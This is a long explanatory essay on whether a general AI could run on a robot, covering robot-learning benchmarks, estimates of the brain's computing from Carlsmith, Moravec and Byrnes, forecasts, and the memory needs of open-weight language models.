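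Sina Tech's *具身操控双双封0！* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 both scored zero for physical manipulation in Robots' Last Exam, a new test based on real workplace jobs such as making milk tea, making coffee and working a till. This report and the previous one can both be right, because an index compares systems with one another, and the best robot controller may still be unable to do these jobs.

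### What holds robots back

A language model will write a limerick about tenancy deposits on request, even if nobody has written one before. Ai and colleagues regard this ability to recombine what a model has learned as the basis of general skill, and say that it has been elusive in robots. Earlier VLAs often struggled even with instructions from their own training data. The tests give some support to each of the three common explanations for this gap.

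The usual explanation is a shortage of data. Language models could be trained on text that people had already put on the web, but people hadn't been posting measurements of their joint angles. Robot data is usually collected by having a person steer a robot by remote control, which is slow and expensive and tends to produce many recordings of the same few tasks. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) describes a VLA trained on about 20,000 hours of recordings from nine kinds of robot. Xiaomi collected more than 100,000 hours by giving people handheld grippers with cameras, so no robot had to be present.

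Robots perform better when they train on more data and on more varied data. Xiaomi's researchers trained a 5-billion-parameter model on up to 20,000 hours of the gripper recordings and tested it on four tidying tasks in unfamiliar rooms. The model succeeded 26% of the time without the recordings, 53% with an eighth of them, and 75% with the full set, although going from half the recordings to all of them added only six points. Ye and colleagues found that replacing 500 hours of repetitive recordings with 500 hours of diverse ones raised performance on simple pick-and-place tasks from 33% to 50%. Ai and colleagues found that removing the most varied fifth of their robot data reduced performance much more than removing a random fifth.

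But a shortage of hours can't fully explain the gap. By the age of 18, a person who sleeps eight hours a night has been awake for about 105,000 hours, which is about the length of Xiaomi's collection. Most 18-year-olds can load an unfamiliar air fryer without coaching. People seem to learn far more from each hour, perhaps because they choose what to try next and feel the result. Robots may be able to learn from some of that human experience. When Ye and colleagues added 12 minutes of video of people doing nine of the new tasks, DreamZero's average on them rose from 38% to 54%, though with standard errors of 8 and 10 points.

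Another explanation is that touch and fine movement are difficult. π0.5, π0.7 and DreamZero all work from camera images and joint positions, with no sense of touch. Ye and colleagues say that DreamZero is weak at jobs needing accuracy finer than a centimetre, such as inserting a key. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) argues that breadth and precision are largely separate problems. If so, recordings from another thousand kitchens might do little to help a robot insert a key.

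In *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a robot had to pick up a phone charger, pass it from one hand to the other and plug it into a power strip. In the standard layout, every failure happened during the insertion. Changing the vision-language model while keeping the same cameras and arms raised success from four attempts in ten to nine in ten. Touch sensors might help further, but poor use of the camera images accounted for a good deal of the difficulty. Playground also reports that performance on precision tasks improved sharply in the three months to November, after a year without measurable progress. That is too fast for a change in robot hands to be the likely cause.

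### Whether larger robot models generalise better

The remaining explanation is that robot models are too small. It matters most for hardware, because larger models would require more computing power on the robot.

Among VLAs of ordinary size, success rates improve little beyond 4 or 5 billion parameters. In Xiaomi's tidying tests, success rose from 61% with 2 billion parameters to 75% with 5 billion, but only to 79% with 10 billion. *StarVLA-α* (2026) found a similar pattern in simulation. On one set of tasks, success rose from 52% at 2 billion parameters to 70% at 4 billion, but only to 72% at 8 billion. Xiaomi's researchers suspect that models of a few billion parameters can already learn most of what the current data contains. If they are right, larger models might become worthwhile as the data grows.

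Size has mattered more for video-based models. In a shorter training run, Ye and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter WAM completed 50% of the work on simple pick-and-place tasks, while a 5-billion-parameter version completed 21%. The smaller model's videos showed things that weren't there, and the robot acted on them. VLAs of both sizes scored zero after training on the same recordings, although they started without the robot experience that commercial VLAs have.

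Yu and colleagues tested a much wider range of model sizes, freezing vision-language models with 2 to 552 billion parameters and training the same design of action network on top of each. In a simulated test with changed objects or surroundings, the policy built on the largest model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 31% for the best policy built on a smaller model. It also learned from fewer examples. With five demonstrations per task, it reached 77% on one set of tasks, compared with 39% for the policy built on a 2-billion-parameter model.

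This is the best evidence for very large robot models, but it doesn't isolate the effect of size. In the test with changed surroundings, scores didn't rise with size between 2 and 32 billion parameters. The two 2-billion models scored 29% and 23%, the 8-billion model 31%, and the two 32-billion models 23% and 30%. Only DeepSeek's model scored much higher, but it also has a different design and received more than twice as many input tokens for each observation, so it may be better for reasons other than size. Plentiful data also closed much of the gap on familiar tasks. With 50 demonstrations per task, a 32-billion model scored 95.2% on the same set of tasks and DeepSeek's scored 95.4%.

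Training on robot data can also make up for a model's smaller size. On the charger task, a policy built on π0.5, a far smaller model already trained on a large amount of robot data, succeeded in 8 of 10 trials in the standard layout and 7 of 15 when the researchers moved things. The giant model succeeded in 9 of 10 and 8 of 15, but one extra success in each setting could easily be luck.

These results are mostly encouraging for robot designers. At 4 bits per parameter, Xiaomi's largest model would need about 5 gigabytes of memory and DreamZero about 7, well within the 128 gigabytes on a Jetson Thor. DeepSeek's full model would need 276 gigabytes, but Yu and colleagues run only the first half of its layers. If the layers are similar in size, that half would need about 138 gigabytes, slightly more than Thor has. These figures don't show whether Thor could run any of the models fast enough.

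The autumn results are less encouraging. The language models at the top of Playground's index run in datacentres, and no small robot model yet matches them. Present evidence therefore suggests that a modest model is enough for movement, but it is less clear how large a model the robot needs to decide what to do in an unfamiliar situation.

### Whether AGI needs a body

The definition of AGI used here leaves out physical skill. The best argument for this is that requiring working hands would exclude someone paralysed from the neck down, who can still run a lettings agency, learn Portuguese or prove a theorem. Nobody would say that the injury had made their intelligence less general.

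People who want to include the body can reply that a paralysed person still has senses, and a brain that evolved to control movement. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1990 that intelligence has to be built up from sensing and acting in the physical world, and that systems made of abstract symbols lack this foundation. Hans Moravec, another roboticist, had pointed out in 1988 that computers could match adults on intelligence tests more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. OpenAI's economic definition also gives a practical reason to include the body, because read literally it covers lifting patients and cooking dinner.

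Results from 2026 count against the strong form of Brooks's view. Models with no bodies have solved famous problems in mathematics, so much abstract reasoning can evidently develop without a body. Moravec's observation has held up much better, since two of the world's most capable models scored zero at making milk tea and coffee. Physical skill seems to be a separate ability that general reasoning can help with but doesn't provide.

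Physical skill may still belong in the definition of AGI as something it can learn. The ten operators in Ai and colleagues' shirt test managed about 80% on their first attempts with unfamiliar arms, helped by an average of 375 hours' experience with other robots. A capable adult can also learn to drive a car or work a digger, which means controlling a large, unfamiliar machine. If an AI had good cameras, a sound robot and months of practice and still couldn't learn to clear a table, it would be hard to say it learned as well as a capable adult. An AGI might therefore start with no physical skill, but it ought to be able to acquire some.

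The dispute affects what a robot is called more than what equipment it needs. A generally intelligent robot that is useful around the house needs one model that can reason and another that can control movement, or a single model that does both. Models that control movement well already fit in a robot's memory, so the size of the whole system depends mainly on how much computing general reasoning needs.

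## What the human brain suggests about the computing needed

The human brain is a general intelligence that already runs inside a mobile body. It weighs about 1.4 kilograms and uses about 20 watts, half of what NVIDIA's robot chip Jetson Thor draws at its lowest setting. On that power it can learn a trade, hold an argument and clear a table. It therefore seems reasonable to expect that general intelligence could fit in a robot.

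### What 20 watts proves

The human brain runs on 20 watts, which shows that general intelligence doesn't physically require megawatts, so nobody can rule out an AGI in a robot on principle. The brain also learns on those same 20 watts, without needing a datacentre for training.

But the brain is made of living cells and works differently from a chip. It stores what it knows in its synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and computes with the same synapses. An ordinary chip keeps a model's parameters in memory and does the arithmetic elsewhere, so it uses time and energy moving numbers back and forth. The brain proves that computing this efficiently is possible, but it doesn't show engineers how to do it in silicon.

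Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, goes further in a passage that the wiki entry *Moore's Law* reproduces. He rejects some forecasters' assumption that an AGI will need as much computing as a brain. By the same logic, he says, it should need 20 watts, as a brain does, and should arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. That conclusion is plainly wrong because chips and brains use energy so differently, and he expects them to use computation just as differently. If he is right, an AGI could need far more computing than a brain does, or far less.

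The human brain is still the only working example of general intelligence, so researchers have tried to estimate its computation in units used for chips, usually floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). The estimates run from 10¹² to 10²⁸, where each step in the exponent is a factor of ten. Thor's advertised speed on 4-bit numbers is about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

### Counting the brain's signals

The most thorough attempt at an estimate is by Joseph Carlsmith, who worked for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith, 2020) describes four methods, which he discussed with more than 30 experts. He was looking for an amount of computing that would be enough for any mental task a brain can do, which may be much more than the minimum. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge with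 only one existing bridge to study. By counting its bricks, the builder can learn how many are enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

Carlsmith's main method is to follow the signals between brain cells. A nerve cell, or neuron, sends a brief electrical pulse called a spike along a fibre that branches to many synapses. At each synapse the spike makes the next neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. He reasons that events inside a cell can affect thinking only by changing the signals the cell sends. A model that gets the signals right can therefore leave out most of the cell's chemistry.

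The calculation multiplies three numbers. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, a spike reaches each one between 0.1 and 1 times a second on average, and a computer needs somewhere between 1 and 100 operations to work out the effect of each spike:

Low: 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s

High: 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

One operation is enough if a spike simply adds the strength of the synapse to a running total in the receiving neuron. The allowance of 100 covers more complicated effects. The computer also has to calculate when each neuron fires, for which Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 operations a second per neuron. With about 10¹¹ neurons, this also comes to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. The top of that range would be enough to run detailed equations of each neuron's voltage, which he expects many computational neuroscientists to consider unnecessary.

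The brain also changes as it learns, and Carlsmith is less sure how much computing this takes. He thinks it probably fits within the same range, partly because many of the changes are slow. He expects the brain's other signals, such as chemicals that spread between cells and local electric fields, to add little to the total. They may matter to thinking, but they are slower, less precise or less common than spikes.

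Different assumptions can give answers outside this range. If a computer had to update every synapse a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike had arrived, it would need at least 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, even with one operation per update. In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues trained a deep neural network to imitate a single neuron. Simulating every neuron in the brain with a network like that could take about 10²¹ FLOP/s.

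There are also reasons for a lower estimate. Groups of neurons often seem to duplicate one another's work, and the brain evolved under limits on size and energy, by gradual changes to what already existed. Carlsmith finds these reasons more convincing than those for a higher estimate. He also notes that it is generally easier to show that an amount of computing is enough than that it is necessary.

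### Checks from the eye, heat and wiring

Another method starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scales up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec used the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He assumed that its job was to detect edges and motion, and estimated that a computer could do this with 10⁹ calculations a second. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether you compare mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Moravec's figure therefore implies 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations a second for the brain.

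The retina does more than Moravec assumed. It adapts to changes in light, anticipates movement and signals when something expected fails to appear. Carlsmith estimates, with great uncertainty, that newer neural networks might need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to predict the whole retina's output. Scaling that up gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain. Disagreement about the retina alone therefore changes the estimate for the brain by a factor of at least 10,000. The newer networks may also use much more computing than the task requires.

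Carlsmith tries the same approach with the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, uses about 10⁹ operations per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that speed takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. In Carlsmith's middle case, fully human recognition would need 100 times as much, or 10¹² FLOP/s, and would occupy between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain. Dividing 10¹² by that fraction gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. His low and high cases widen the range to between 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁷. He describes the inputs as "very made-up", so the result is best read as a sign that the spike count isn't wildly too low.

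Physics may set an upper limit on the brain's computing. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain's 20 watts allow at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. If every operation erases at least 8 bits, the limit is near 10²¹ FLOP/s. With the multiplier circuits in today's chips, which erase many more bits per operation, it would be about 10¹⁹. The limit isn't certain, because the brain doesn't have to compute in steps that resemble a chip's, and in theory a machine can do a great deal of computing while erasing very little. Even so, several of the experts were confident that the brain's real requirement is far below the limit.

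The last method is based on how quickly the brain moves information around. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, loosely estimated that the brain is no better at this than NVIDIA's V100, an older datacentre chip. The V100 performs up to about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so perhaps the brain does no more than that. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* uses a similar idea but reaches a higher figure. It treats each spike crossing a synapse as one step through a network, and estimates that the brain takes between 2 × 10¹³ and 6 × 10¹⁴ such steps a second. Supercomputers perform 500 to 600 operations for each step. If the brain had the same ratio, which there is no particular reason to expect, it would perform roughly 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

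Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and he puts the chance that the task needs more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%. This makes a modest requirement plausible but far from established, because "more likely than not" could mean only slightly above 50%, and the two figures differ by a factor of a million.

It also assumes the right software, which might be extremely hard to create. When Carlsmith was writing, the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could already perform 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, more than the top of his spike-counting range, but nobody knew how to run an AGI on it. Moravec had predicted in 1988 that a supercomputer would match the brain before 2010 and that a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. On the lower estimates of the brain's computing power, supercomputers did match it before 2010, but this didn't produce human-level AI.

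### Copying a brain or matching it

Some much higher estimates are for emulating a brain, meaning running a working copy of it in software. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom made such estimates in 2008, and AI Impacts lists their results for the three levels of detail that participants in their workshop found most plausible. A network of simplified spiking neurons would need 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Modelling the electrical behaviour of the cells in detail would need 10²² FLOP/s, and including their chemistry would need 10²⁵. Sandberg and Bostrom thought $1 million might buy enough ordinary computing for the simplest of these in 2042 and for the most detailed in 2087.

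K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, considered what the brain accomplishes rather than how to copy it, comparing narrow AI systems with parts of the brain that do similar jobs. He concluded that a machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would exceed the brain's basic capacity. His method has the same weakness as Moravec's, since an AI system may do only some of what the matching part of the brain does.

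| Estimate | Basis | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Edge and motion detection in the retina, scaled up | 10¹²–10¹⁵ |
| Drexler | AI systems compared with parts of the brain | Under 10¹⁵ |
| Carlsmith, signals | 1–100 operations per spike at a synapse | 10¹³–10¹⁷ |
| Carlsmith, visual cortex | Image recognition, scaled up | 10¹³–3 × 10¹⁷ |
| AI Impacts | Communication between neurons | 10¹⁶–3 × 10¹⁷ |
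| Sandberg and Bostrom | Emulation with simplified neurons | 10¹⁸ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Emulation with detailed electrical behaviour | 10²² |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Emulation including cell chemistry | 10²⁵ |

An AGI doesn't have to be a copy of a person's brain, so the emulation figures are a poor guide to the computing a robot would need, unless emulation turns out to be the only way to build an AGI. That is unlikely, because the language models that now prove theorems weren't built by copying a brain.

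### The case for one gaming PC

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, argues in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) that a single gaming PC could probably run a human-level AGI. He is 75% confident that one with an RTX 4090, a high-end NVIDIA graphics card of the time, could do so at human speed, and 85% confident that one on sale in 2033 could do so at a fifth of human speed or faster. His main concern is how hard such a system would be to control.

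Byrnes sets a higher bar than matching a capable adult, requiring an AGI to be as good at original science as John von Neumann, one of the great mathematicians of the twentieth century. But he estimates the computing needed to run the system about three years after the method becomes widely known, when engineers have had time to make it efficient, so his estimate closely fits the question of what a finished, optimised AGI would need.

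He starts with Carlsmith's spike count and takes the low end of nearly every range. He thinks 10¹⁴ is a much better estimate of the number of synapses than 10¹⁵, because the higher figure seems to assume that every neuron has as many connections as the large ones in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. That leaves 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes through synapses each second. He allows one operation per spike, because a synapse may do something as simple as helping to decide whether enough signals have arrived together.

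Byrnes then argues that even this is generous. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them, which takes far more work. Simulating neurons to think might be wasteful in the same way. He guesses that a sensible program could save a factor of about 100, though he admits he doesn't justify the number. He therefore calls 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a very conservative upper limit. The RTX 4090 can perform 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

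An AGI also has to store what it knows, and Byrnes estimates how much space that takes from the size of a language model. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and he guesses that it could be compressed to about 100 gigabytes without much loss. He also guesses that it holds 100 times as much knowledge of grammar, vocabulary, celebrities and insects as any person does, so a person's knowledge of these things would take up about 1 gigabyte. He thinks that sort of knowledge occupies roughly a tenth of the cortex, so the whole cortex might hold about 10 gigabytes.

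As a check, Byrnes calculates that storing 100 bits every second for 25 years would also come to about 10 gigabytes, and he suspects that even this rate is too high. Ten gigabytes spread over 100 trillion synapses is only about a thousandth of a bit per synapse. He suggests that the brain needs so many synapses because they compute as well as store information. If a thousand different calculations use one fact, the brain may need a thousand synapses to hold it. The part of the brain that handles vision, for example, has to learn to detect edges separately for each small patch of the view. An artificial network can learn this once and use the same parameters everywhere.

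The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory and can read about 1,000 gigabytes a second. It could hold 10 gigabytes of knowledge and read all of it about 100 times a second. Byrnes considered this very likely to be enough for thinking at human speed, though he had no rigorous argument for it.

In June 2024 Byrnes raised the memory figure after a reader reminded him of people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimates the text alone would take about 3 gigabytes in compact form, and possibly much more. He now prefers to say a person stores no more than about 100 gigabytes.

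Byrnes kept his 75% and 85% figures, saying he had already allowed for errors of this size. But the new limit makes the argument for a single card much weaker. The card could read all 100 gigabytes only 10 times a second, instead of 100, and storing that much would take five cards. Thor's 128 gigabytes would be enough, though it reads its memory more slowly. But 100 gigabytes is an upper limit, so the true requirement could still be small enough for one card.

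The PC could also keep most of the knowledge in its slower main memory and load only what is needed. Byrnes's original post gives some support for this. People often need a hint before they can recall something, which wouldn't happen if the brain searched its entire memory with every thought. Most of what a person knows seems to go unused at any given moment. An AGI that worked the same way might need much less fast memory than total storage, as long as it could find the right facts in time.

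### Sparse circuits and slow memory

In the best reply, a commenter on Byrnes's post accepts that the brain's synapses handle about 10¹⁴ spikes a second, but not that a graphics card rated at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s could do the same work.

A graphics card reaches its rated speed when it multiplies large, full grids of numbers. Each neuron in the brain connects to only a small fraction of the others, so a grid representing the brain's connections would consist mostly of zeros, and the card would spend most of its time multiplying by zero. The commenter estimates that the grid would have at least 10¹⁵ entries and that the card would have to work through it 100 times a second. That comes to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a thousand times Byrnes's figure.

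Memory bandwidth makes the problem worse. A robot running one mind can't use each byte it reads from memory for many requests, as a datacentre can, so it would need to read roughly one byte for each operation, or 10¹⁴ bytes a second. An RTX 4090 can read 10¹² bytes a second, so the robot would need about 100 of these cards.

One hundred cards would be fast enough but would have too little memory. Together they hold 2.4 terabytes, while storing one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses would take 100 terabytes, or more than 4,000 cards. Another commenter, a computer engineer, similarly calculates that 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each would require 68 terabytes. The engineer estimates that a machine with enough memory would need 960 datacentre chips and cost perhaps $50 million.

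Jacob Cannell, who has written at length about how efficient the brain is, raised a related objection when he read a draft of the post. Byrnes summarises it as a trade-off between memory and computing. A printed multiplication table takes up more paper than the rules for multiplying, but it gives the answer faster. If the brain works more like the table, compressing its contents into 10 gigabytes would require far more calculation to get anything out.

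Byrnes answers that, if this were so, the brain should get much more thinking out of each operation than a compact language model does. He counts one forward and one backward pass through GPT-3 as a single thought, lasting about 0.3 seconds, and estimates that it takes 3 × 10¹¹ operations. If the whole cortex runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and a tenth of it does comparable work, the brain uses 3 × 10¹² operations in the same time, which makes it a tenth as efficient as GPT-3 by this measure.

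Byrnes's figure for GPT-3 is too low. At two operations per parameter, the forward pass takes 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations, and the backward pass, which a network needs only when it is learning, takes about twice that. This cuts GPT-3's advantage to a factor of about three. The first commenter uses a lower figure for the brain and considers the two roughly equal. Neither comparison suggests that having so many synapses saves the brain much arithmetic, so Byrnes's argument is stronger on this point.

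A 100-gigabyte version of GPT-3 would take about a tenth of a second for each pass on hardware that reads 1,000 gigabytes a second, which is faster than people talk. An AGI would need 100 cards only if it had to store and read something on the scale of the brain's synapses. Byrnes sees no reason why it should, since existing networks for recognising speech, interpreting images and controlling robots take up a tiny fraction of 68 terabytes. An engineer who understood what a cluster of 100 neurons was doing could write a program to do the same job without simulating the neurons.

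The commenter replies that GPT-3 corresponds only to the brain's language areas, and that those areas learn from perhaps a hundredth of the data. On this view, the brain is like a much larger model with much less training, and its size helps it learn from so few examples. Byrnes thinks people can work out unfamiliar problems mainly because of how the brain learns. This is the central disagreement, and comparing operation counts can't resolve it. If Byrnes is right, a better learning method could make a small AGI possible. If size is what allows people to learn quickly, a compact model might know a great deal but be slow to learn a new job.

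Language models have since become more like the brain in that they can activate only a small part of their network at each step. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, uses only 3.2% of its trillion parameters at a time. It selects them in large blocks, so a chip can skip the inactive parameters instead of multiplying by zeros. This weakens the objection about sparse circuits, but the machine still needs enough memory to hold all trillion parameters.

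### Learning and power

A robot that keeps learning may need more memory than one that has stopped. In his 2024 update, Byrnes says he had confused the amount of useful information in a brain with the capacity it needs in order to learn. While people are learning, they may have to keep track of a huge number of half-formed ideas, most of which turn out to be wrong, and they can discard these once the learning is done. This would explain why engineers get better results by training a large model and then shrinking it than by training a small one from the start.

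Byrnes thinks a real AGI must learn continuously, but he expects the spare ideas to matter in less than 1% of the brain's activity, so the system could work from a compact store the rest of the time. The researcher known as davidad gives a much higher estimate of the computing needed for learning. He suggests that each synapse has about ten changing quantities, which a computer would need to update about 100 times a second. For 10¹⁴ synapses, that would take 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, though he says his estimate would be much lower for a system that had finished learning.

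The brain at least suggests that learning need not take as much computing as it does in today's AI. Raising a newborn to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain activity as one year of the engineer's work. Byrnes quotes an estimate by the AI analyst Holden Karnofsky that the same ratio for AI systems might be several hundred million. Nobody has a good explanation for the difference.

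Power matters much more for a robot than for Byrnes's gaming PC. Byrnes argues that even an AGI using 1,000 times as much power as a brain would be cheap to run. It would draw 20 kilowatts, which costs $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. That argument holds for a machine plugged into a wall, but the same load would empty a robot's 2-kilowatt-hour battery in six minutes. A single RTX 4090 is rated at 450 watts, more than 20 times what a brain uses.

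Some of that energy goes to moving data. Fetching one byte from a graphics card's memory takes at least about 10⁻¹¹ joules, so fetching 10¹⁴ bytes a second would use a kilowatt or more before the chip did any arithmetic. The brain avoids most of this energy use because it stores information where it computes. The 20-watt argument is therefore most relevant to future chips that combine memory and computing similarly. To run on present chips, an AGI would have to be much more compact than the brain's wiring.

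### Guesses far below and far above

Yudkowsky has suggested that the computing needed could be far lower than Byrnes thinks. He has said that a superintelligence could probably run a human-equivalent mind on a 286, a computer chip from 1982, and that human programmers might eventually manage it on a home computer from 1995, after something like a hundred or a thousand years of work. Byrnes couldn't find any written argument for these claims, and he doubts the one about the 286. The chip can address only 16 megabytes of memory, which seems too little to hold what a person needs to know. It would also struggle to process even a modest video feed. At 640 by 480 pixels and 30 frames a second, the feed contains more than nine million pixels each second, about one for each of the chip's clock cycles.

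Chess offers a more reasonable argument for a low figure. People once thought that playing it well took the full power of human intelligence. Christiano pointed out in 2018 that a computation much smaller than an insect's brain can play far better than any person. Byrnes estimates that such a program needs fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honeybee has about a billion synapses. Science and engineering probably make better use of a human brain than chess does, but nobody knows how much better. The comparison is weaker evidence about a general system, which would have to do thousands of different things and choose between them.

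Most of the predictions that the forecasting site Metaculus has collected since 2019 are much higher. In *How many FLOPS for human-level AGI?*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2019) asks how much computing a human-level system will need to run at about the speed of human thought. The system could be an emulated brain, an AI that passes a demanding version of the Turing test, or a computer that matches human intelligence in some other way. The answer has to come from a published estimate that is accurate to within a factor of five.

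Metaculus' *What will the necessary computational power to replicate human mental capability…* (2019) had a median of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s from 108 forecasters when Byrnes wrote his post, and he considered that at least 3,000 times too high. The median had fallen to 1.6 × 10¹⁷ by autumn 2024 and to 9.9 × 10¹⁶, from 127 forecasters, by autumn 2025. The latest figure is a third of the first, but still about 1,000 times Byrnes's upper limit and 100 times the amount that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough.

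The forecasts behind the median differ widely. In the 2024 reading of Anthony Aguirre's question, the middle half of the forecast ran from 6.8 × 10¹⁴ to 4.3 × 10¹⁹, so the upper figure was more than 60,000 times the lower. About 7% of the probability was below 10¹² and about 5% above 10²⁶. This range includes both an AGI that runs on a single chip and one that fills a datacentre.

Byrnes found only one specific argument for the high numbers in the Metaculus discussion. It came from Aguirre, who would be surprised if evolution had not brought the brain within a factor of a hundred or so of the Landauer limit. Byrnes replies that much of the brain's energy goes on carrying signals, which isn't computing. A spike uses energy along the whole length of a fibre and arrives with the same information it had at the start.

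Byrnes also suggests that the forecasters may have had a different kind of machine in mind. A huge language model might pass the tests in the question by brute force, without being able to do science like von Neumann. The question measures the computing needed five years after the first success, but such a system might still be very large by then. Byrnes expects the kind of AGI he has in mind to come from a method nobody has found yet. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that once researchers are on the right track, going from a seemingly irrelevant system to superintelligence might take no more than 30 person-years of work. His gaming PC estimate depends on somebody finding that method, so it doesn't imply that today's language models can shrink enough to fit on such a machine.

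## What general models need and what a robot can carry

The brain estimates vary so widely partly because nobody knows how to write software that thinks as a brain does. For the most general AI of 2026, some developers publish the size of their software. Comparing those sizes with what a robot can carry answers the question more directly, though only for AI built the way it is now.

### How large the leading models are

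OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their best models, so the next best guide is open-weight models, whose sizes are public. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the flagship model of Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, has 2.8 trillion parameters, with about 104 billion active at a time. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model card of a predecessor of the same size, explains that so few are active because the network selects only 16 of its 896 blocks, called experts, for each token.

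| Model | Parameters | Active per token | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2,800 billion | 104 billion | 1,400 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,600 billion | 49 billion | 800 GB |
| Amazon Ergo | 1,100 billion | 55 billion | 550 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 748 billion | 16 billion | 374 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 142 GB |

The figures for the two V4 models come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). V4.1-Flash's total includes a lookup table of 196 billion parameters, which the model uses sparingly and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) counts separately from the main network. The figures in the memory column are slightly too low because 4-bit formats also store scaling factors and usually keep some layers at higher precision. TrustList's *Ergo* (2026) lists the 4-bit download of Amazon's model as 626 gigabytes.

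Even the largest of these models doesn't match the best closed ones at everything. Amazon (2026) compared several models when it launched Ergo. On one software test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 78% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75%, but on a test of scientific work Kimi scored 36% and Fable 70%. Fable may have done better on the scientific work because it is larger or was trained better.

A smaller model may lose specialist knowledge first. DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash matches leading closed models on most benchmarks but trails much larger models on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. Matching a capable adult doesn't require expertise in every science, so an AGI might not need trillions of parameters, unless the abilities that current models lack require extra parameters.

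A model also needs memory for the conversation so far, because it stores intermediate results for every token it reads or writes. DeepSeek's first model used about 390 kilobytes per token, so a million tokens would have filled about 390 gigabytes. V4.1-Flash uses 890 bytes per token, or less than one gigabyte for a million tokens.

That removes a serious obstacle for robots, but a million tokens still covers little experience. Chiam and colleagues say that a robot's model receives each camera frame as tens to a few hundred tokens. At 100 tokens a frame and two frames a second, a robot would reach a million tokens in 83 minutes. After that, it would have to rely on notes to remember earlier work, such as which desks it had cleared.

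### Long reasoning and many copies

Kimi K3 writes out its reasoning before every reply, and users can adjust its effort level but can't turn this off. In Amazon's tests on software tasks, Ergo averaged 14.3 minutes per task and Kimi K3.1 Pro averaged 21.7, both on datacentre hardware.

Amazon's cloud service runs Ergo at more than 400 tokens a second. If the model spent half of those 14.3 minutes writing at that speed, it produced about 170,000 tokens. At ten tokens a second, the same text would take nearly five hours. Clearing a table needs far less reasoning than a software task, but a general system should be able to do both.

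Some of the most famous results also took many copies of a model. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down, settling a question open for about 90 years. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports the company's claim that it used 10,000 agents. Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents reached the result about 88 hours after the first ones started, and that checking the proof by computer took another 17 hours.

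If all 10,000 agents had worked the whole time, a single agent would have needed 880,000 hours, or about 100 years. The true figure is lower because OpenAI set its agents to work on several problems at once. Few capable adults could solve a Millennium Prize problem in a century, so we can't use this figure to estimate the minimum computing an AGI needs.

Single runs are a fairer comparison. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes the model reproducing a set of astrophysics results in about two hours, which would typically take an experienced researcher one to two weeks. In another run, it worked alone for 48 hours to design a small chip. A robot needs only one mind, so its hardware has to run just one copy of the model at a useful speed. If there was time, that copy could do jobs usually split among several, such as doing a task and then checking the work, one after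 another.

Moonshot AI recommends running Kimi K3 on 64 or more chips, but that is to serve many users efficiently. The model takes up 1,400 gigabytes, which could barely fit on five of NVIDIA's B300s, a current datacentre chip with 288 gigabytes of memory.

### Power, heat and weight

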